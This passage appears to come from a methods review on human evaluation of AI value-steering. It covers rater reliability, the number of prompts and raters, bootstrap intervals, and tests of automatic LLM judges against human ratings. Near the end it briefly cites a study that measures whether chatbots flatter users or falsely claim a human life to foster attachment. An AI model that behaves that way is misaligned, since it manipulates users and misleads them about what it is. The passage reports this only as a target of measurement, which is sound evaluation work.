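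More time very likely helps, though none of these experiments changed only the time limit. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Their timed raters, choosing between two options, got more than 40% wrong even before the model had learned to mislead them, which isn't much better than guessing. Setting a minimum time helps less. Crowdworkers in *Style Over Substance* didn't check facts reliably despite an enforced delay.

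Tools can improve judgments if they leave the decision to the rater. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers' majority vote. But on the 280 of the 1,918 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

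They then gave raters help with the 280 difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that raters got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much, including when it was wrong. The benefit of search results disappeared as raters gained practice, so a tool that helps new raters may not help experienced ones.

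AI critiques have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which an AI critic outperformed individual people at reviewing, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. They also cite evidence that debate helps a judge only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

### Checking raters when there is no known answer

Most of these remedies rely on facts someone can look up. Value judgments rarely have a known answer, so planted errors and similar checks test raters' attention and bias more than the correctness of their labels. Gating questions and obvious cases can show that raters understand a definition, but not that they are right about harder cases such as the family feast.

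Bias is easier to test because the test doesn't require a correct label. Researchers can rewrite a reply to be longer or to use bullet points, keep its advice the same, and give the two versions to different raters. If the longer version gets higher scores for security, raters are responding to its form. The same design can test whether labels or the name of the steering method affect scores.

Tone is harder to separate from values. "Keep your savings in the bank" puts security first more clearly than "You might want to think about keeping some savings in the bank", so a rater who scores the first sentence higher on security may be right. Before collecting ratings, researchers have to decide whether a firmer tone counts as stronger value expression and tell the raters what they decided.

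Raters of values can't use search results the way Jain and colleagues' workers did. The closest equivalent is to keep the definition and a few examples on screen. Showing an AI's suggested label would be risky because raters may simply accept it, which would make their ratings useless for checking that AI.

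## How many outputs and how many raters

Sampling error arises because a study covers only some of the outputs a method could produce and only some of the people who could judge them. The prompts may happen to suit one steering method, and the raters may happen to like its outputs. A study can have many outputs but very few raters, as when Jin and colleagues had three people rate 300 outputs.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, which had the same imbalance. Eight language models summarized 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the emotion, producing 6,960 ratings. When they treated the three raters as the only people whose opinions mattered, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, meaning chance was an unlikely explanation.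 None of the differences were significant when they treated the raters as a sample of Bangla speakers.

The raters liked different models. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another did not score longer outputs higher. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish first or last depending on who was left out.

When the same raters judge two methods on the same prompts, the variance of the measured gap between the methods is roughly

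σ_P²/N + σ_R²/R + σ_E²/T.

N is the number of prompts, R is the number of raters, and T is the number of times a rater judged both methods' outputs for one prompt. σ_P² is how much the gap between the methods varies from prompt to prompt, σ_R² is how much it varies from rater to rater, and σ_E² is the remaining noise. A prompt that is equally easy for both methods doesn't change the gap, and neither does a rater who is equally harsh on both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for benchmarks that language models score.

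Adding prompts does not change the middle term. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would bring the reliability of their models' average scores to the usual target of 0.8. With 290 sentences, they estimate that reaching the target would take 27 raters. That is probably too few, because the estimate seems to treat the observed spread between the models' averages as real differences between the models, and disagreement among the raters alone could have produced a spread that large.

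Automatic judges have the same limit. On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Anand found that a single judge from a panel of six current models couldn't reach 0.8 however many questions it judged. Adding raters has a limit too, since even a thousand can't show how a method does on prompts nobody included.

### Choosing the outputs

The simplest approach is to draw prompts at random from a defined pool, such as one month of real requests for advice. The control success rate then estimates the rate for that pool, though not for other kinds of request. But random sampling yields few examples of rare values. If 2% of requests involve power, a sample of 100 will contain about two.

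Stratified sampling fixes the number of prompts for each value and draws them at random within each. Jin and colleagues did this with ten prompts per value. This covers every value, but it also gives each one equal weight in the overall success rate, regardless of how often it comes up in real requests. Suppose a method succeeds on 90% of security prompts and 50% of tradition prompts. A study with equal numbers of each would report 70%. If 80% of real requests involved security and the rest tradition, the method would succeed on 82% of them. Researchers who know how common each value is can reweight the results, as they can with groups of raters.

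Ten prompts are also too few to measure how well a method works for any one value. If a method succeeds on eight of ten, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Adding prompts would help more than generating ten outputs from each prompt, because outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Researchers can also pick outputs because they look clear or informative. The Russian texts that two models had labeled alike were a sample of this kind. Anand had a separate automatic judge score candidate questions, then kept those on which different systems got the most different scores. Differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores on these questions, compared with 4% to 5% on random questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. (Random questions from a third benchmark, Arena-Hard, did slightly better than the selected ones, at 19.2%.)

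Researchers can use a selected sample to find out which of two methods is better or whether raters understand a definition, but not to estimate how often a method succeeds on ordinary requests. Agreement on clear cases will also overstate agreement on the rest. The selection has to be fair to both methods. If researchers keep only prompts on which their own method did well in testing, even perfect raters will give a misleading result.

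### The reliability of an average

Averaging several people's ratings of the same output cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

R₁, the reliability of a single rater, is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. R_k is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of k people.

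Suppose R₁ is 0.2. With three raters, the formula gives 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 8 raters to 16 adds 0.13, and the next 0.10 takes another 20 people.

Researchers don't know R₁ in advance, so they need a pilot. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) wanted a reliability of at least 0.75 for ratings of how creative AI agents' drawings were. They estimated R₁ at 0.33 from a pilot of 30 drawings. At that value, seven raters per drawing would have been enough. Because the pilot was small, they planned for the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.21, and used 12 raters. In the main study, agreement between single raters was only 0.25 (alpha), and the average of 12 had a reliability of 0.80. Seven raters would have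 given about 0.70, below the target.

Judgments that depend on context may need more raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning, estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it.

The formula assumes that any added raters have the same reliability as the existing ones and the same average correlation with everyone else. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five automatic judges and treats the result as an upper bound because the judges come from different companies. With human raters, the assumption fails if a study starts with three briefed students and then adds crowdworkers.

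The study of X posts allows a rough check of the formula. Two raters' rankings of the values in a post had an average correlation of 0.20, and the median post had six raters. Under the formula's assumptions, one rater's ranking should correlate at about 0.33 with the average of the other five, but the actual correlation was 0.26. Rounded averages and many tied scores of zero may explain some of the shortfall, but the shortfall is still a reason not to trust the table above to the second decimal.

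R₁ also depends on how much the texts differ. Raters who can easily tell replies that embrace tradition from replies that ignore it will have a lower R₁ if every reply is mildly traditional, even though their judgment hasn't changed.

A high R_k is not evidence that the ratings are valid. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares a panel of five crowdworkers with a panel of three experts. For relevance, the average rating had a reliability of 0.82 for the crowdworkers and 0.71 for the experts. Most of the difference comes from panel size, since three crowdworkers would have reached about 0.73. Neither number measures whether a panel understood relevance correctly.

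### More outputs, or more ratings of each?

Published advice conflicts on whether to rate more outputs or collect more ratings per output. A team that can afford 1,000 ratings, for example, could collect one for each of 1,000 outputs or ten for each of 100.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, favor rating more outputs over collecting more ratings of each. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators per document. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study would agree. A result counted as stable only if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original study came out in the same order in the repeat. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies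 with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

In the variance formula above, if the number of raters and the total number of ratings are fixed, extra ratings of the same output leave the rater and noise terms unchanged but reduce the number of prompts N, which increases the prompt term. One rating per output is therefore the best use of the money when comparing two methods' average success.

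Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated human ratings that resembled real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, along with two models that rated the same posts. Model A answered just as people did, and model B was slightly off. They then examined how easily a statistical test could detect that A was better.

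Whether it was better to have more posts or more ratings per post depended on the metric. When the metric was the average distance between a model's mean rating of a post and people's mean rating of it, fewer posts with more ratings each gave clearer results, up to about 100 ratings per post. Another metric counted the posts on which model A's mean rating was closer to people's than model B's was, and it worked better with more posts. If A's error on a post is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins. If noise raises A's error to 0.11, A still wins. Making each mean more precise therefore changes this count little, whereas the same noise changes the average distance.

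In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this to ratings with categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reveal the difference between two simulated models, and the best number of ratings per item at that total. The table shows their results for two metrics. One checks whether a model matches the majority label, and the other compares the full spread of answers.

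| Ratings modeled on | Majority label: total ratings | Per item | Spread of answers: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, which gives an overall sense of quality, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals, which shows more about particular dishes. Korn and Welty recommend more items for matching a majority vote and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion.

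That is sensible, but the large numbers in the table call for caution. Five hundred ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because the researchers mixed the same proportion of noise into model B's answers on every item. Real steering methods are less even, so one may do well on security but fail on tradition, and six prompts can't cover ten values. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected data. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the goal. For the same metric and totals, 5 to 7 gave the narrowest confidence intervals.

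Someone who is strict about one conversation is usually strict about the next, but the earlier simulations treated each item's ratings as if they came from new people. In their 2026 study of annotator modeling, Pandita and colleagues kept track of who gave each rating. In DICES, this raised the best number of ratings per conversation for a distance metric from 40 to 100, the most they tested, so the true best could be higher. For toxicity comments, which the same people had rated in batches, the total number of ratings needed to compare models on the majority label rose from 500 to 2,500.

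Every rater in DICES judged every conversation, so 100 ratings per conversation also means 100 people. The simulation therefore can't separate the benefit of more ratings per item from the benefit of more people. In most studies, a team can choose the two separately, for example by collecting one rating per output but dividing the outputs among 50 raters. Sadab and Sakhawat had too few raters, and they could have fixed this by spreading the same number of ratings per summary over more people.

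Much of the dispute therefore arises because the ratings serve different purposes. To find out which method succeeds more often, researchers need many prompts and many people, but only one rating per output. They need dozens of ratings of the same reply to learn whether people are divided over it. Checking an automatic judge on single replies takes an intermediate number of ratings per reply, which can be calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula. Riley and colleagues also used trained professionals and caution that their advice may suit non-experts less well.

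### Resampling both raters and prompts

An ordinary bootstrap redraws individual ratings from the sample, as if each came from a different person judging a different output. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) redraws raters and items instead. The steps below are for a study in which most raters judge most prompts.

1. Arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt. Each cell holds that rater's answers for both methods.
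2. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Draw the prompts in the same way, separately from the raters. If the study was stratified, draw within each value.
4. Keep the cells where a drawn rater meets a drawn prompt. If a rater came up twice and a prompt three times, that cell counts six times. Empty cells stay empty.
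5. Calculate the gap between the two methods.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Resampling individual ratings usually makes the confidence interval too narrow, because it treats a thousand ratings from three people as independent when they reflect only three people's habits. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), which uses movie ratings as its example, warns that the ordinary bootstrap's variance will be "far too small" when differences between raters dominate.

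Jin and colleagues' raters said yes to ConVA's outputs 42 percentage points more often than to the plain prompt's. Each method had 300 ratings, and treating these as independent gives an interval of about 7 points either side of that difference. But the ratings covered only 100 outputs per method, and the three raters nearly always agreed, so the ratings were not independent. Counting outputs instead widens the interval to about 12 points either side, assuming the two methods' results on the same prompt are independent. A 42-point gap is convincing with either interval, but a 10-point gap would be convincing only with the narrower one.

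Neither interval accounts for the chance that three other raters would have judged differently. The two-way bootstrap is meant to, but with three raters it can draw only ten combinations, so the result is crude. The method isn't exact with more raters either. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when the same raters judge the same items.

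### A plan for comparing two steering methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether method B conveys the target value more often than method A, and would switch to B for a gain of 10 percentage points. Its study needs enough power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Both methods should answer the same prompts. The variance of the gap is then the variance of the difference between paired scores, divided by the number of prompts, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out. For yes/no ratings, 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about

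N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

prompts. Here g is the gap to detect and d is the share of prompts on which a rater says yes to one method's output but not the other's. If d is 24%, a gap of 20 points takes about 40 prompts, 10 points takes about 180, and 5 points takes about 750. These numbers leave out differences between raters, so the team should plan for more.

The team starts with a pilot on 30 prompts that it won't use again. The pilot shows whether raters understand the question and gives rough estimates of d and R₁. The team should plan for the pessimistic end of each estimate, as the PainterBench team did.

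For the main study, the team draws 24 prompts at random for each of the ten Schwartz values, 240 in all, and recruits 24 raters. Each rater judges both methods' outputs for ten prompts, one per value, for a total of 480 ratings. In Riley and colleagues' simulations, giving all the outputs for a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for one of the two language pairs, compared with assigning them freely. The outputs appear in random order without the methods' names, and the two outputs for a prompt don't appear next to each other.

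Each rater then supplies one number, the yes rate for B minus the yes rate for A, and the result is the average of the 24 numbers. Suppose the true gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points. (In Jin and colleagues' study, the three raters' gaps between ConVA and the plain prompt were 40, 47 and 40 points.) The standard error is then

√(0.23/240 + 0.05²/24) = 0.033,

or 3.3 points, and power is a little over 80%. If three people shared the same 240 prompts, the standard error would be 4.2 points and power would be 66% at best. Even with unlimited prompts, three raters couldn't bring the standard error below 2.9 points.

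To get an interval, the team redraws the 24 raters, each with all ten of their prompts. It shouldn't redraw the prompts separately. No two raters share a prompt in this part of the study, so redrawing both would count the same noise more than once and make the interval too wide.

The team can't measure how well raters agree from one rating per output, so it picks three prompts per value at random and has four more raters judge both outputs for each. This adds ten ratings per person and gives 60 outputs with five ratings each. If R₁ is at least 0.45, the averages of those five ratings will have a reliability of at least 0.8, good enough to compare with an automatic judge. The team leaves the extra ratings out of the main comparison so that these 30 prompts don't count more than the others.

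The total is 720 ratings, compared with 900 in Jin and colleagues' study of three methods. Each person's 30 ratings should take about 15 minutes.

The plan can't show which method is better for each value. With 24 prompts, the interval for a single value would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Its design had enough items to detect a 70% preference over an even split, but only about 45% power to compare its 12 teaching skills with one another. To detect a 10-point gap for every value, a team would need at least 180 prompts for each, or 1,800 in all.

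## Testing automatic judges against human ratings

Researchers usually defend an automatic judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, such as the kappa of 0.88 between GPT-4o and the majority vote of Jin and colleagues' raters. Such a figure means little unless readers also know how well people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with a person 75% of the time is poor if two people agree 95% of the time, but if they agree only 70% of the time, the judge agrees with people slightly more often than they agree with each other.

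### Checking two judges with about 100 people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used automatic judges to score about 140,000 replies, most of them advice that a model had tailored to a particular person. GPT-4o scored logical quality from 1 to 5. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly each reply expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values, from 1 to 6. The researchers then ran two human studies, one for each judge.

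In the study of logical quality, 52 people gave 549 ratings of 299 replies. They used the same rubric as the judge and didn't know which method had produced each reply. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between a person and the judge. On average, people scored replies 0.26 points higher than the judge did.

In the study of value expression, 51 people each rated ten replies on six values, producing 3,060 ratings. Five of the ten replies were unsteered, and five came from a prompt that named the two values most relevant to the user and the question. The correlation between the human ratings and the automatic judge's scores was 0.48.

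| Average human rating (1 to 6) | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The differences come from unrounded averages. If steering had no effect, a difference as large as 0.19 would turn up about 3% of the time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that both judges "track human judgment".

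### What "tracking" can mean when people barely agree

The claim is easiest to support for averages. People and the judge ranked the three kinds of reply in the same order for logical quality. But there are only six possible orders, so a judge that scored at random would match the human order one time in six.

For single replies, the claim rests on the judge agreeing with people twice as strongly as they agree with each other. Noise in people's ratings could produce this result even if the judge is no better than a human. Suppose each person's score combines a view that everyone shares with a random personal error. If two people's scores correlate at r, each person's scores correlate at √r with the shared view. With r at 0.10, a judge whose scores matched the shared view exactly would correlate at only √0.10, or about 0.32, with any one person's scores.

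The judge's 0.21 is two thirds of that ceiling. On the same assumptions, its scores would correlate at about 0.67 with the average of a very large panel, though this treats weighted kappa as a correlation, which is only roughly right. So the judge may follow the shared view fairly well, even though that view explains only a tenth of the variation in people's scores.

The estimate of 0.67 is uncertain, however, because at most 250 of the replies had more than one human rating. The true agreement between people could easily be 0.20 instead of 0.10, which would lower the judge's implied correlation with a large panel to 0.47.

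The 0.48 for value expression is harder to interpret, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't compare it with their own raters' agreement with each other. They call it substantial because Epstein and colleagues found that people agree only moderately about values. But that finding concerned the ranking of values within posts on X, and agreement about advice could be quite different. If two people's ratings of these replies have a correlation of 0.25, the ceiling for the judge's correlation is 0.50, and the judge has nearly reached it. The ceiling rises to 0.77 if their correlation is 0.60, which would leave the judge well below it.

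A judge could also achieve much of the 0.48 correlation without reading the replies. People rated relevant values about 1.1 points higher than irrelevant ones, whether or not the reply was steered. A program could use only the question's topic to give every relevant value one score and every irrelevant value a lower one. If the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a six-point scale, the program's scores would have a correlation of about 0.37 with them. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for relevant values, since steering is meant to change those.

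The judge and the people also answered slightly different questions. People rated how much a reply emphasized a value. The judge used a scale from "not like this concept at all" to "very much like this concept", and was instructed that a text reflects a concept if it supports that concept. The two scores can differ, as with the text that dismissed job security.

The study of value expression tested only prompting, the weakest of the three steering methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose it partly so that changes in writing style from further training wouldn't affect the result. They argue that the judge should agree with people at least as well on the stronger methods, whose replies show the values more clearly. That is plausible, but in their study of logical quality, the judge was close to people on unsteered replies and much harsher than people on replies from a model with further training,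 so its agreement with people may depend on the steering method.

### The alternative annotator test

Correlations and kappas have no built-in threshold for when a judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test. It checks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does.

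1. Have at least three raters and the judge label the same items. Fifty to 100 items are usually enough.
2. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and do the same for the rater who was left out. For categories such as yes and no, the measure is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores (the root mean square).
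3. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the left-out rater, and H, the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether J is greater than H − ε. The cost allowance ε gives the judge some credit for being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled (students, for example) and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
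5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every rater, then correct the p-values for multiple tests, because each extra test is another chance of a false pass. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for the fact that the tests share raters.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters against whom the judge passed. If it is at least 0.5, the judge can stand in for a rater.

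The test in step 4 is a paired t-test. On each item, let d be 1 if the rater did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 for a tie. With n items, a mean difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

A strongly negative t favors the judge.

### A worked example

Suppose three students and an automatic judge say whether each of 80 replies expresses security. With three human raters and yes/no answers, the judge ties with each student on most replies. It beats a student only when that student disagrees with both other students and the judge. It loses only when all three students disagree with it, so it loses to all of them on the same replies.

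Say the students unanimously disagree with the judge on 8 replies. Student A alone disagrees with the others on 10 replies, B on 2 and C on none. The allowance for students is 0.15.

| Student left out | Judge better | Student better | Tied | d̄ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 62 | −0.025 | 0.0008 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 70 | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 72 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

For student B, s is 0.348, so t is (0.075 − 0.15) / (0.348 / √80), or −1.93, which gives the p-value of 0.029.

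Without a correction, the judge would pass against A and B because both p-values are below 0.05. Its winning rate would be two thirds, enough to replace a rater. The correction sets stricter limits: 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. Only the p-value for A meets its limit, so the winning rate is one third and the judge fails.

If the researchers had called the same three people experts and used an allowance of 0.2, the judge would have passed against all of them. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the ratings. The allowance also lets a judge pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

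### What a pass is worth

Calderon and colleagues tried their test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 and earlier. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench, where raters compare two chatbot conversations. On SummEval, the expert ratings of summaries that Fabbri and colleagues collected, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed once the prompt included four examples with human scores.

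Whether a model passed also depended on which quality the raters judged. In a dataset of chatbot replies to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the ten qualities. A test of one overall score would not have shown these differences.

The test is weak when nearly every answer is the same. SummEval's experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models, also gave nearly everything the top score, and it passed on consistency while stronger models failed. Jin and colleagues' fluency ratings are similarly one-sided. A program that labeled all 300 of their outputs "fluent" would pass against each of the three raters, even with an allowance of 0.1, because all three disagreed with it on only 14 outputs. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would expose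 such a program.

Poor raters also make the test easier to pass. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues made the human labels noisier and found that a judge of the same quality then needed fewer items to pass. They recommend reporting how well the raters agreed and using an allowance of 0.1 or less when agreement was low. With an allowance that small, the test typically requires 100 to 150 items.

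Calderon and colleagues' definition of an ideal judge also fits some value judgments poorly. When raters choose among categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority label. If four of five raters label the reply about Grandmother's feast "tradition" and the fifth chooses "conformity", a judge that answers "conformity" loses to each of the four on that item, even though its reading is reasonable. They describe a version of the test for subjective tasks that gives minority opinions more weight.

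### Pooled labels are an easier target

The alternative annotator test compares both the judge and the left-out rater with the same remaining raters. Many studies make a less even comparison, between how well the judge agrees with a pooled label and how well individual people agree with one another.

A pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating because it contains less individual error. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.20, one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.33 with the average of five others. A language model that also scored 0.33 against that average would be exactly as good as one extra rater, but a paper could compare 0.33 with 0.20 and report that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

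In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in software engineering, where researchers use automatic judges to rate texts about code. They reanalyzed three sets of human ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (short notes in which programmers describe a change) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. For each set, they chose the judge that had done best in the original study.

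The researchers compare the judge with a matched human baseline. They leave out one rater, pool the others' ratings and measure how well the left-out rater agrees with the pooled label. They repeat this for every rater and combine the results into one figure (alpha), which they can compare with the judge's agreement with the pooled label.

| Quality rated | Agreement among people | Judge with pooled label | Matched human baseline |
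|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a commit message explains why the code changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Whether a summary of Java code covers the content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, the judge appears to outperform people only when the baseline is not matched. The judge scored below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons that He and colleagues made, although the gap for explanations was only 0.03 and the gap for readability could be due to chance.

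The comparison isn't quite exact, because the judge is scored against the pooled label of all the raters, while each person is scored against the pooled label of the other raters. The method also needs at least four raters. With three, the left-out person is scored against a label made from only two ratings, which is hardly less noisy than a single rating.

Researchers can avoid pooling ratings by comparing the judge with one human rater at a time. The judge's average agreement with a single rater was 0.65 on whether commit messages explained the change, compared with 0.69 between two raters. For readability, the figures were 0.11 and 0.18.

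### A person who looks superhuman

Even with a matched baseline, an automatic judge can appear to outperform people on the items people disagree about most. He et al. looked at code summaries that had received three different scores for how well they covered the content. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was about zero for both, so the model appeared to lead by 0.43 on average.

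The lead may come from how the researchers picked the summaries. If 100 yes/no items were chosen because two raters disagreed on them, those two would agree on none. A third person must side with one of them on every item, so even someone tossing a coin would agree with each on about half. The third person looks better only because nobody used their answers to choose the items.

He and colleagues checked this by holding out one of the three raters and treating that person as the judge, using only summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out rater's apparent superhuman lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions.

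The commit messages had six raters, which allowed a cleaner check. On the half of the messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label on explanations was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. The matched baseline raised the human figure to 0.57. When He and colleagues used three of the raters to pick the disputed messages and only the other three to compare GPT-4 with people, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. It kept a small advantage of 0.07 over individual raters, but that comparison used the same people to pick the messages and to set the human standard.

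This matters for value judgments because disputed items are common. A claim that an automatic judge is "more consistent than people on ambiguous replies" should be checked with the same control, which takes no extra ratings.

### Newer models and a single score

More capable models didn't reliably make better judges in this setting. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and with two methods that combine the ratings of several AI agents. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. On whether commit messages explained the change, the three newer models scored between 0.60 and 0.64 against the pooled label, well below GPT-4's 0.75. The multi-agent methods did better on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46, statistically level with people.

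The newer models were at a disadvantage because they ran on prompts that other researchers had written for older models. They may also have detected faults that the raters missed, which would lower their agreement with the raters without making them worse judges. Still newer models, such as GPT-6-Astra, could do better. But a research team can't assume that a newer judge's scores will be closer to people's, so it should check them against human ratings again after upgrading.

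For studies that need one number, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement (HCA). A score of 0 means the judge is no closer to people than a program that draws scores at random according to how often people use each one. A score of 1 means it is as close to them as they are to each other. The formula is

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ).

For item i, Rᵢ is the average distance between a human score and the random program's score, Jᵢ is the average distance between a human score and the judge's score, and Hᵢ is the average distance between two human scores. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Hᵢ, or zero if human scores are further from each other than from random scores, on average.

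He and colleagues give an example with three items on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people score the first item 5, 5 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. The judge is 1 point away from people, the random program would be 2 points away, and people don't differ at all. On the second item, people give 4, 4 and 3 and the judge gives 4, so the distances are 0.33 for the judge, 1.33 for the random program and 0.67 between people. The third item, with human scores of 1, 3 and 5, gets no weight. HCA is then

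(2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60.

HCA depends mostly on clear items, which makes it useful for ranking judges. It would give little or no weight to a reply that people read in several reasonable ways, so a high HCA wouldn't show that the judge handles such replies well.

### Which value studies made a fair comparison

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with individual human raters before using it to re-rank people's feeds on X. They took 4,562 posts from Epstein and colleagues' study that at least four people had rated for the 19 values. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6. A single rater's scores were 1.07 points from the other raters' average. Single raters were closer than GPT-4o on only three values (stimulation, hedonism and achievement), by at most 0.21 points.

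The objection about pooled labels mostly doesn't apply to this comparison, because the person and the model are both compared with averaged ratings. The average used for GPT-4o includes one more rater, but with four to six raters per post, that would explain only about 0.02 to 0.03 of the 0.12-point difference.

Another problem is that average distance rewards a scorer who gives mostly zeros, as the ratings of dominance showed. GPT-4o's slight advantage over a person could therefore come partly from giving fewer stray high scores. When Epstein and colleagues used rank correlation instead, on posts from the same collection, GPT-4o without extra training agreed with individual raters slightly less well than they agreed with each other.

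Poole and Jahanbakhsh also made a fair comparison for logical quality, because they compared the judge with individual people. Their study of value expression has no such comparison, and neither does Kim and colleagues' check of *VALUEFLOW*. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a majority vote but compared their raters with each other, which is unfair in principle. This makes little difference in their case because the raters nearly always agreed, leaving few errors for the majority vote to remove.

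### Judging safety

An automatic judge's agreement with people about safety can vary with the topic of the request. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 2,303 pairs of replies to risky requests. Three specially trained annotators had compared the replies in each pair for safety. The models agreed with the annotators' majority vote between 62% and 71% of the time. No model reached 60% agreement on requests about self-harm, while the best one reached 78% on requests about child sexual abuse material.

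Agreement was higher in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which asked narrower questions. The study measured whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have a human life. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether a reply broke one specific rule. Six people, working in pairs, checked 90 of the judge's decisions. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.76 between two people. These figures are comparable because both measure agreement with an individual. With only 90 items, the interval for agreement between two people runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

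In a second study, with 20 replies for each of nine rules, the overall figure was 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 for people, but the figures differed greatly between rules.

| Rule | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invent personal experiences | 0.90 | 0.95 |
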